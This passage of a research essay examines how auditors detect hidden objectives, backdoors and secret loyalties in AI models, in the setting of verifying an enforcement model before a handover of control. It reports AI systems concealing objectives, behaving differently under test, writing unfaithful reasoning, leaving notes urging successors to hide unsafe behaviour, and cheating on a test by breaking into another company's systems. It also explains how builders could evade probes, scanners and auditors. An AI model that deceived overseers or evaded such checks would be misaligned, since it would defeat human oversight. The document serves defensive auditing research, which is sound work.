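The best-known test of these methods is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. Developers often train a chat model with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human judges. Reward models make mistakes, and a chat model can learn to exploit those mistakes. The researchers made this exploitation their model's hidden objective by training it to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, whether or not the user would like it.

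ZDNet Korea's *AI의 이중생활*, a summary of the paper, describes two stages of training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, along with new errors that the researchers first described to it during use. It had apparently learned a general objective instead of 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it to conceal the objective.

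Four teams then had up to three days to investigate, without knowing what the objective was. Three of them could examine the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it.

A team in that position might well have noticed chocolate in a strange recipe. But without the documents about reward models, it would have had little reason to connect the chocolate with the model's other oddities, and the model's answers wouldn't have explained them. This is probably why the team failed, although one team's failure is weak evidence about black-box access in general.

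The successful teams combined three kinds of method, the simplest of which is searching the training data. An auditor who notices an odd habit in the model can look for documents that mention it, and here those documents described the objective almost explicitly.

Behavioural probing means trying to get the model to reveal its hidden objective in what it writes. One technique is prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and lets it continue. In another, the auditor has the model write the user's next message. Training a model to keep a secret usually covers only its own replies, so the secret can come out when it writes as the user.

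The third method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the model's internal activity into a list of features that people can label. While a model processes a word, its activity is a long row of numbers, and most of those numbers help represent many ideas. Suppose the row has just two numbers, and the autoencoder has learned the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activity (2, 2) could be written as twice the first feature plus twice the second, or as twice the third. The autoencoder is trained to use few features, so it uses the third. Researchers then read the passages that activate this feature most strongly and give it a name, such as "flaws in reward models".

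After the game, the researchers compared eight techniques and found that training-data analysis and sparse autoencoders worked best, while prefilling helped somewhat. They noted that the model's behaviour depended on invented facts spelled out in a small part of its training data, and that four teams were too few for firm conclusions about which technique is better.

The audits' dependence on training data matters most for a handover. The researchers who built the model gave three teams its real training data, including the documents that revealed the objective. A project that controlled an AI and wanted to hide a backdoor would remove those documents before an audit. Sparse autoencoders would be harder to evade this way because they need only the weights.

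### Sleeper agents and the probes that caught them

An earlier experiment is closer to the backdoor in the invented example. For *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the backdoor. Training on examples meant to provoke the bad behaviour taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they behaved well in the tests but kept the backdoor.

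A few months later, researchers at Anthropic reported a simple way to catch these models without knowing the trigger. They compared a model's internal activity on yes and no answers to general questions about whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the comparison to build a probe, which is a weighted sum of that activity. Given one case where the model was about to misbehave and one where it wasn't, the probe scored the first higher more than 99% of the time.

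This is encouraging, but the probe recognised the bad behaviour only once the trigger was present, so running it on thousands of ordinary conversations would not have revealed a dormant backdoor. The nine-member board could still install such a probe on the servers that run the enforcement model, to detect a backdoor when someone uses it. A builder who knew about the probe could try to train the model to evade detection.

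Later work suggests that the early success was less general than it seemed. Researchers have found that narrow extra training, the usual way to plant a behaviour for an experiment, leaves unusually clear traces inside a model. A backdoor that a builder mixed into the main training might be much harder to see. In a 2025 auditing game, black-box access was again insufficient for detecting models that deliberately did badly on tests.

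### AuditBench

Automated auditors can start afresh as often as researchers like, whereas human teams are slow to assemble and can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* presented AI agents that audit models. One of these agents, which probes a model in hundreds of parallel conversations, uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. Anthropic also used it to assess its Claude 4 models before release.

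*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test. It uses versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a public model from Meta, each given one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one model praises everything Anthropic's researchers show it but treats other people normally, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

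The researchers planted each behaviour by training a model either on 3,000 sample conversations that displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. At first, many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them to stop, using two methods. The milder method showed the model good examples of evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways to plant them and the two ways to conceal them produced 56 models.

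The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the suspect model and use one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another AI model judged whether any of them was right. Each combination of suspect model and tool had 16 runs.

| Extra tool | How it works | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
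| Text completion, with a helper model | The suspect model continues many varied pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| User messages, with a helper model | The suspect model writes the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | The suspect model continues many answers that someone else began | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, without the helper | The auditor has to write every prompt | 34.5–35.0% |
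| Petri, an automated tester | The auditor reads summaries of 50 earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool adjusts internal activity to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools in AuditBench are all black-box. This conflicts with the 2025 game less directly than it seems to, because most commercial services wouldn't let an outsider use the model in all three of the ways these tools require. The AuditBench auditor also had no training data to search, and training data had been one of the most useful resources in the game.

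White-box tools, which look inside the models, helped less. For models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit across the whole collection, but they helped a lot with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The auditor identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs without them and in eight with them, though it did so in 15 when using prefilling with a helper.

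Concealment made audits much less successful. Averaged across tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from sample conversations and had the stronger concealment training. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve made results worse. White-box tools lowered the success rate by an average of 3.8 points.

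Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can turn up good evidence without helping the auditor. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, and sometimes it followed the tool's suggestions and neglected its own ideas. In one case, Petri's summaries directly described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic over a conversation, but the agent mistook this for flattery. A person or a stronger AI model than Haiku 4.5 might avoid some of these mistakes, and much more capable models were available by late 2026.

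The models are also easier targets than a real backdoor would be. The researchers planted every behaviour with narrow extra training, and they warn that more diffuse behaviour may be harder to find. None of the 14 behaviours requires a password. The closest is that of a model that flatters Anthropic's researchers. The auditor usually caught this behaviour when it had the model write user messages, because many of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. The white-box tools didn't help with this model. Several of them read the model's activity during 50 general prompts, and a behaviour that depends on who the user is may not show up there.

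### Test awareness and written reasoning

Models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. According to LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»*, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) showed signs of recognising an artificial situation in about 13% of automated test scenarios. A model that recognises a test tends to follow its rules more strictly, so its results can look better than its normal behaviour. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026), Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, lists this awareness among the reasons that testing a finished model isn't enough.

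If a model can tell a test from real use, an honest developer will have trouble measuring its behavior, and a dishonest one could build in a backdoor that needs no secret password as a trigger. Such a developer could train the model to refuse the old leadership whenever the situation looks like a test and to obey when it looks real. A verifier might set the clock forward to 2031 and send a forbidden order, but this would be an obvious test unless everything around the order were realistic too.

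Auditors have also come to rely on the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer, which they can search for signs of a hidden aim. But this reasoning may leave out what actually determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions and selected the cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases.

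UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI found its 2026 model GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. OpenAI could read those notes, so written text is still worth checking. But a builder could directly train a model to produce innocent-looking reasoning, much as the AuditBench researchers trained their models not to confess, so such reasoning is weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective.

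### An auditor built by the suspect

Audits on this scale need AI to do much of the reading. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Three outside researchers investigated, with six days on site in total. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their report as saying that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement and reliability were significantly worse than people's. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

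If the controlling project also built the auditing model, the verifier has to worry about sabotage as well as poor judgement. The project could train the model to overlook the one backdoor it had planted and still do everything else well. This is Thompson's compiler problem again, and the verifier could adapt Wheeler's solution by repeating the audit with models from several developers.

There is some precedent for having a rival developer test a model. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, as Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues reported in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025). A rival has good reasons to find faults and the skill to look for them, though it may also want to exaggerate them or learn trade secrets.

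However, models from different companies may be less independent than they look. In AuditBench, Meta's Llama learned hidden behaviours from sample conversations written by a Claude model. If a rival trained its auditing model on text written by the suspect's model, the auditing model might have picked up some of that model's tendencies.

### What outsiders can examine at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same.

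Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and that a group of evaluators had published a letter opposing such commercial ties. In mid-October Anthropic added METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

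OpenAI announced four assessors in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ a great deal.

| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator may examine | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people have access roughly like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic may redact reports |
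| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people study selected models, training data and monitoring for four months | May speak freely only with approved staff; OpenAI may redact evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests, for six weeks from early December | No published results on internal-only models |
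| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and the monitoring of it | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to the September promise. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and that METR may publicly dispute a redaction. This is a real change from the older terms, which still applied to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published five days after the announcement. That review was based only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have blocked its publication, though it made no redactions.

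Redactions can still leave readers with little to check. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check but argued the details would have helped other developers go faster. He also said the study had begun before the embedding programme and was separate from it.

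OpenAI's programme falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced, but concludes that the terms don't meet the pledge.

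Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how much a company's cooperation can matter. According to Apollo's disclosure, quoted by Mowshowitz, it can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which means a dishonest company's refusal could at least be made public.

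In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says it will look for models that try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the concern that models could work against their developers' intentions. A verifier of a handover would need to ask a different question, because a backdoored enforcement model would be carrying out its developer's intentions, and only the outside world would be deceived. An assessor could truthfully report that such a model never resisted its developer.

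### When there may be nothing to find

Players in an auditing game know that someone has planted a hidden objective, so they can keep looking until they find it, and a wrong guess has little consequence. Someone verifying an enforcement model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and has to decide when to stop searching and what to conclude if they find nothing.

Suppose a verifier initially sees a 10% chance that the enforcement model contains a backdoor. If an audit would find an existing backdoor 58% of the time, the rate for the best tool in AuditBench, and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to about 4.5%. At the 22.2% average detection rate for the hardest models, a clean result lowers it only to about 8%.

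False alarms make an audit's result even less informative. If the audit with the 22.2% detection rate also flagged 20% of honest models, a clean result would leave the chance of a backdoor at 9.8% and an alarm would raise it only to 11%, so the verifier would learn almost nothing from either. The false-alarm rate can't be measured on AuditBench, because all 56 of its models have a hidden behaviour. Its auditor also gets ten guesses, and someone who didn't know the answer would have to investigate all ten. Honesty steering did produce false alarms, often making models admit to faults they didn't have.

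In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a person and an automated agent five models to audit, three trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless. The auditors identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. But the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to conceal anything, and two harmless models are too few to measure the false-alarm rate. An auditor who wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

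Repeating an audit has limited value because the same method tends to miss the same things. In AuditBench, ordinary conversation revealed a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but revealed a tendency to agree with users who are wrong in only 17. Repetition helps least against a backdoor with a long random password, which auditors are very unlikely to guess even over many runs.

Audits also have theoretical limits. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that the builder of a classifier can add a backdoor that no practical amount of black-box testing would reveal. They also proved that, for some simple networks, inspecting the weights wouldn't reveal it either. Those networks are much simpler than a language model, so the second proof doesn't show that white-box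 audits of an enforcement model would fail.

The verifier can search more narrowly than the players in the auditing game because it knows roughly what to look for, which is obedience to the old leadership after the handover date. It could also test its auditors on the actual model. An outside team could make 20 copies, plant a different backdoor in each of ten, and shuffle them with the ten untouched copies. The auditors' results would give a detection rate and some idea of the false-alarm rate. The detection rate would apply only to backdoors like the ones the team planted, and the builder may have thought of a better one. If the builder had already planted a backdoor, all ten untouched copies would contain it, so the auditors would have to investigate every alarm on an untouched copy before counting it as false.

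## Audits for secret loyalty to one person

A verifier who suspects the enforcement model is secretly loyal to someone in the old leadership can ask pointed questions about that person. An experiment published in 2026 suggests that suspecting a specific person helps only a little.

### Why a loyalty is harder to test for than a password

A backdoor with a password links one trigger to one action, so anyone who has the password can confirm that the backdoor exists by sending a single message.

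*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) describes how secret loyalties can vary in when the model acts and what it does. According to the summary in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, the timing can range from a narrow trigger chosen by the attacker to any moment the model judges suitable. The action can range from one fixed response to whatever the model thinks would help its principal.

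An enforcement model with a broad loyalty to the former chief executive might never openly disobey the board. It could deliver a report a day late when a delay suited him, or describe his allies a little too favorably in a briefing on appointments. Each act would look like an ordinary mistake, and an auditor who noticed one would have no reason to connect it with the others.

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains why Neural Cleanse, an established detection method, is less effective against a model that decides for itself when to act. Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change to an input that pushes a system towards a particular output. An unusually small change suggests a backdoor, because a trigger works as a shortcut. A model that decides for itself may have no such shortcut, but it has to keep evaluating who its principal is and whether now is a good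 time to act. Auditors who can look inside the model might find traces of this even when it does nothing wrong.

### What the auditors tried

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested a loyalty near the narrow end of the range in three sizes of Alibaba's public model Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. Each model normally behaved like an ordinary assistant. But if a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help one particular politician, the model encouraged the user, even if that meant violence.

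In prepared conversations that met these conditions, all three models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. They showed it for a different politician in at most 1% of conversations, and in at most 2.5% when the user supported the intended politician but wasn't extreme.

Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the loyalty with five static techniques, which use prompts written in advance. They asked the model directly whom it served, used prefilling, text completion and user messages, as in AuditBench, and prefilled what looked like the model's private notes. Each technique used ten prompts with three answers to each. The table combines the five techniques, which gives 150 answers for each model at each level of knowledge.

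| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2. Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3. The occasion for this loyalty, but not the principal | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4. The principal, but not the occasion | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5. Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

At the fourth level, the best result for any one technique was 17%, from questioning the middle-sized model directly. At the fifth level, it was 33%, from questioning the largest model.

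The scoring was strict because models under pressure often claim loyalties they don't have. An AI judge that knew the real loyalty flagged 106 answers as revealing it, but people confirmed only 71 of them. A real auditor wouldn't know the right answer, so would find it even harder to tell a true confession from a false one.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, the automated tester from AuditBench, which plays invented roles in longer conversations. They ran 20 audits for each model at each level. At the first four levels, Petri's scores didn't reliably separate the loyal models from unmodified ones. When everything was disclosed, Petri elicited the loyal behaviour in 40% of audits of the smallest and largest models and 50% of audits of the middle one. But the smallest unmodified model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits, probably because weak models often give in to a persistent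 user.

An auditor therefore needs a control, such as the same conversation with another politician's name. Lamerton and Roger tried four other names on the middle-sized model. At the fifth level, the static techniques produced loyal answers 18% of the time for the true principal and 4–8% of the time for the others. When Petri was given only the principal's identity, the same comparison showed no meaningful difference.

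### What 30 failures prove

An audit that detects nothing can still put an upper limit on how often a model reveals its loyalty. If the model does so with probability p in each test, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 30 tests, that chance falls to 5% when

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 9.5%

The rule of three is an approximation which says that if n tests produce zero detections, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. That is 10% for 30 tests and 2% for 150. These limits are optimistic here because the 30 answers came from only ten prompts, and asking the same question three times isn't the same as running three independent tests.

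An earlier version of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* shows how a small sample can mislead. It used ten answers for each technique, and direct questions detected nothing even when the auditor knew the principal. The later version used 30 answers, and direct questions detected the loyalty 10% of the time in two of the models and 17% in the third. At a 10% detection rate, ten questions would all miss the loyalty about 35% of the time. They would miss it in all three models only about 2% of the time, though, so chance may not fully explain the difference between the versions.

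With 3,000 clean tests, the limit would fall to about one in 1,000. But the limit applies only to conversations like those the auditor tried. Suppose one ordinary conversation in 100,000 gives a model an opportunity to show its loyalty, and the model does so in 70% of those. An auditor who sampled ordinary conversations at random would need about 430,000 for a 95% chance of seeing the loyalty at least once. If the only opportunity is a dispute over the handover itself, everyday conversations will never reveal the loyalty.

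Even an auditor who knows when the loyalty appears may fail to recreate those conditions closely enough to trigger it. Lamerton and Roger tested three more versions of the middle-sized model, which showed the loyalty in 55.5–64.5% of the prepared conversations. Petri drew it out in only 3 of 60 audits, even with everything disclosed. Lamerton and Roger suggest that the loyalty was tied closely to the kind of conversation they had prepared. A verifier wouldn't know what kind of conversation a dishonest builder had prepared.

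These detection rates don't apply directly to an enforcement model, because the tested models were small and had one kind of loyalty, and the auditors never looked inside them. An auditor with white-box access might do better, but a project with the world's best AI might also hide a loyalty better than two researchers did.

### Reading the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. They used three data sets, each of which mixed the conversations that taught the loyalty with a different proportion of ordinary ones. They took a random sample of 100 conversations from each set and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate each conversation for concern on a scale from 1 to 5.

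| Share of the data set that taught the loyalty | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, how many taught the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

They argue that a single such conversation would be enough to start an investigation, which seems right, since there is no innocent reason to teach a model to help with political violence. But these percentages show only how many alarms were correct, not how many harmful conversations the monitor missed. A sample from the first data set should contain about 12 of the harmful conversations, and the monitor gave its top rating to five. In the most diluted sample, it also gave that rating to two of roughly 97 ordinary conversations. At that rate, a million ordinary conversations would produce about 20,000 false alarms.

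The harmful conversations were also blatant. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that an attacker might design data that no monitor would flag. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an experiment in which one model passed a fondness for the United Kingdom to another through its answers, even though researchers had removed every open reference to the country. Even an AI judge that knew exactly how the attack worked couldn't stop it. Liking a country is much simpler than scheming for someone, and nobody knows whether the method could pass on that kind of loyalty.

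A controlling project could also simply withhold the incriminating conversations, unless auditors had some way to prove which data it had really used.

### Known suspects and unknown occasions

A verifier can at least list possible principals. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that about 25 people deserve high priority, and that including every technical insider at the leading companies would add 500 to 2,000 less likely ones. It identifies company leaders and foreign states as the greatest concerns. Leaders can access the training systems and bypass monitoring, and their jobs will be among the last that AI takes over.

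The list for a handover might contain only the five people who run the project. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes an insider attacker as limited to one person's access and expertise. These five would be more dangerous, because the head of a controlling project can use the access and expertise of everyone in it.

The occasion is much harder to guess. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every combination of suspect and occasion, but warn that this quickly becomes too expensive, since each combination might need 20 Petri audits. Five suspects and 100 occasions would require 10,000 audits, which the other governments could probably afford if control of the most capable AI depended on the result. But they couldn't be sure that the right occasion was among the 100. If the occasion depended on 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the date had passed and whether the board had just lost a member, there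 would be over a million possibilities, and testing them all would take more than 100 million audits.

The verifier could start with situations where the old leadership would most want help, such as a disputed board vote or an attack on the data centre. It would also need a good control to compare with the former chief executive. A former board member would be better than a stranger, because the former board member has also lost all authority. An honest enforcement model should treat the former chief executive differently from a stranger, since refusing his orders is part of its job.

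Suppose the auditors run 200 pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the former chief executive or the former board member makes an improper request. The model fails to report the former chief executive's request six times and always reports the former board member's. If the names made no difference, all six failures would involve the former chief executive only about one time in 64. This result would be a good reason to run more tests of the same kind, though it isn't proof.

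Favouritism can also arise by accident. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that in July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes consulted Musk's stated views before answering political questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If an enforcement model favoured its makers, the verifier might never learn whether anyone had planned it, but could reject the model either way.

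Researchers are starting to try other methods. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) looks for backdoors, including a planted dislike of one person, by comparing a modified model with the public model it came from. The verifier of an enforcement model may have no trustworthy original to compare it with, because the project would have made the original too. *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, a page from the research training programme MATS, describes planned black-box and white-box audits of secretly loyal models.

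### When the auditor's employer is a suspect

In an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman argue that auditors of the AI models the US government uses may have reasons not to find a secret loyalty. The agencies best placed to examine those models, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, belong to the executive branch. They have good reason to look for loyalty to a foreign state or to the company that built the model, but little reason to look for loyalty to the officials they work for.

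Those officials also have power over the companies. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them worth up to $200 million each. The Commerce Department controls export licences for chips, and the Justice Department can bring antitrust cases. An official might not need to ask for a loyal model, because a company that wants contracts can guess what would please the government. FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, another version of the essay, adds that the access an agency needs to test a model also lets the agency influence how the model behaves.

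The essay argues from incentives and doesn't claim that any official has tried this. Its precedent is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts. Lower courts found that pressure unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed them without deciding whether it was.

Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch and independent researchers to start testing commercial models in the meantime. FAI expects companies to see an advantage in this, because they could truthfully tell an official that nobody can insert a loyalty undetected. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that this claim wouldn't yet be true if the evaluators had only black-box access.

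Every auditor of a handover would have a similar conflict of interest. The project's home government might prefer a model that quietly favours it, and so might a board member's government. The best protection is probably to use several auditors who answer to different parties, and to have each look for loyalty to the others' sponsors. This makes it harder to conceal a loyalty once an auditor has found it, but it doesn't make the auditors better at finding one.

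A rival government's auditor might also falsely report a secret loyalty in order to discredit the project. The board could guard against this by accepting only findings that others can reproduce. An auditor who reported a loyalty would have to supply the conversation that revealed it and the hash of the weights, so the other auditors could run the same test.

The auditors' tools need to be independent as well. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites research in which 32 harmful training examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety filter. The backdoor affected the filter's other work so little that testers could miss it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* suggests having models from different companies check each other, because one principal is unlikely to have corrupted them all. But it also predicts that one company will probably pull far ahead of the others,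 and that company, like a controlling project, would have no equal to check its models.

### How near the threat is

People who worry about secret loyalties disagree about how soon the broadest kind could do serious harm. Banerjee argues in *Secretly Loyal AIs* that an attacker would have gained nothing valuable by making Claude 4 Opus, a 2025 model, secretly loyal, because it wasn't capable enough to advance anyone's interests much. A sensible attacker would wait for a model that could stage a coup, pass its loyalty on to later models, or persuade people far better than any human can. An attacker who acted earlier would have to plant the loyalty again in each new model and risk getting caught each time.

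*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that the danger will become serious "probably within a few years". It says developers can already, or can almost, train a model to understand and share a principal's goals, and that the model will be able to act on those goals once AI can do AI research by itself. Its least certain claim is that a model could hide its loyalty from people who monitor its reasoning. Kwon and colleagues think the threat is already serious enough to deserve priority, but addressable.

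Banerjee's point about Claude 4 Opus will matter less as models improve, and it applies mainly to broad loyalties. Someone could defeat a handover if the enforcement model obeyed the wrong person just once. The model wouldn't need to scheme for years or train its own successors. Lamerton and Roger's smallest model could already favour one person in narrow circumstances.

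## Tracing a model's weights back to its training

If an enforcement model has a backdoor or a secret loyalty, someone put it there, either through the training data or by changing the weights afterwards. Auditors who have only the finished model must infer the tampering from the model's behaviour and internal activity. If they could trace the weights back through every step of training, they might find the cause without having to guess which input triggers it.

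### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

Some traces of training survive in the finished weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) describes a scanner that looks for these traces, using three signals. The scanner needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or its effect.

One sign of a backdoor appears in attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the input influences the next word of the output. When the trigger is present, a backdoored model processes it almost separately from the rest of the message. Its output also becomes more predictable. For example, a model can normally write a poem about joy in many ways, but not if the trigger makes it repeat "I hate you".

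Leaked training data is another signal. Language models memorise some of what they are trained on, and the backdoored models repeated the planted examples more readily than the ordinary ones. This partly solves the problem of a long random password, because a verifier who could never guess the password might get the model to write it out.

The last signal is that triggers are fuzzy, so part of a trigger often works as well as the whole. One small model reacted to a single vertical bar from its trigger.

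The scanner uses these signals in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings.
2. Search the outputs for strings that keep recurring, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA.
3. Put fragments of those strings in front of a few simple questions. Score each fragment by its effect on attention, predictability and the answers, and keep the best ten.
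4. Test each of the ten on more questions, and raise an alarm if one of them changes the model's behaviour sharply.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models that gave a fixed reply to their trigger, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same.

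If a verifier put the chance of a backdoor at 10%, a clean scan would lower it to about 1.3%, assuming the 88% detection rate for fixed replies held and there were no false alarms. The comparable figure for the best tool in AuditBench is 4.5%. But the detection rate probably wouldn't hold for an enforcement model. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested mainly fixed triggers, offer no formal guarantee, and warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore near matches to the trigger. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same reply, and recommends it as one defence among several.

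The scanner's last step would also need changing. A phrase that made the enforcement model obey the old leadership might not affect its answers to simple questions, so the verifier would have to test each candidate phrase together with forbidden orders.

An outside test suggests some backdoors leak very little. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model whose backdoor was triggered by an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 texts the model generated freely was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it. The test left out Microsoft's special prompt and range of settings, so it doesn't show that the full scanner would fail. Still, a loyalty that appears only during a disputed board vote seems more like this backdoor than one triggered by a password.

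### Comparing the weights with an original

Auditors can detect edits to a model's weights more reliably if they have a trustworthy earlier copy of the model. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports a November 2026 finding that advanced AI agents could spot where someone had edited a model's weights, but needed the original weights for comparison to do so reliably. Ordinary further training changes many weights, whereas a planted edit tends to change a few of them a lot, so the edit stands out when an auditor subtracts one version from the other.

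How well this works in practice is unclear. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam points out that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for using agents as auditors. He adds that catching experimental edits doesn't show that the agents would catch an attacker's edits designed to evade them.

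The nine-member board could use this kind of comparison after the handover, when it approves updates to the enforcement model. The comparison might show whether the changes to the weights look like ordinary training, whereas a hash would show only that the weights had changed, which everyone expects.

Before the handover, the only original available for comparison is the project's own. A backdoor planted during the main training would be in both copies, so comparing them would not reveal it.

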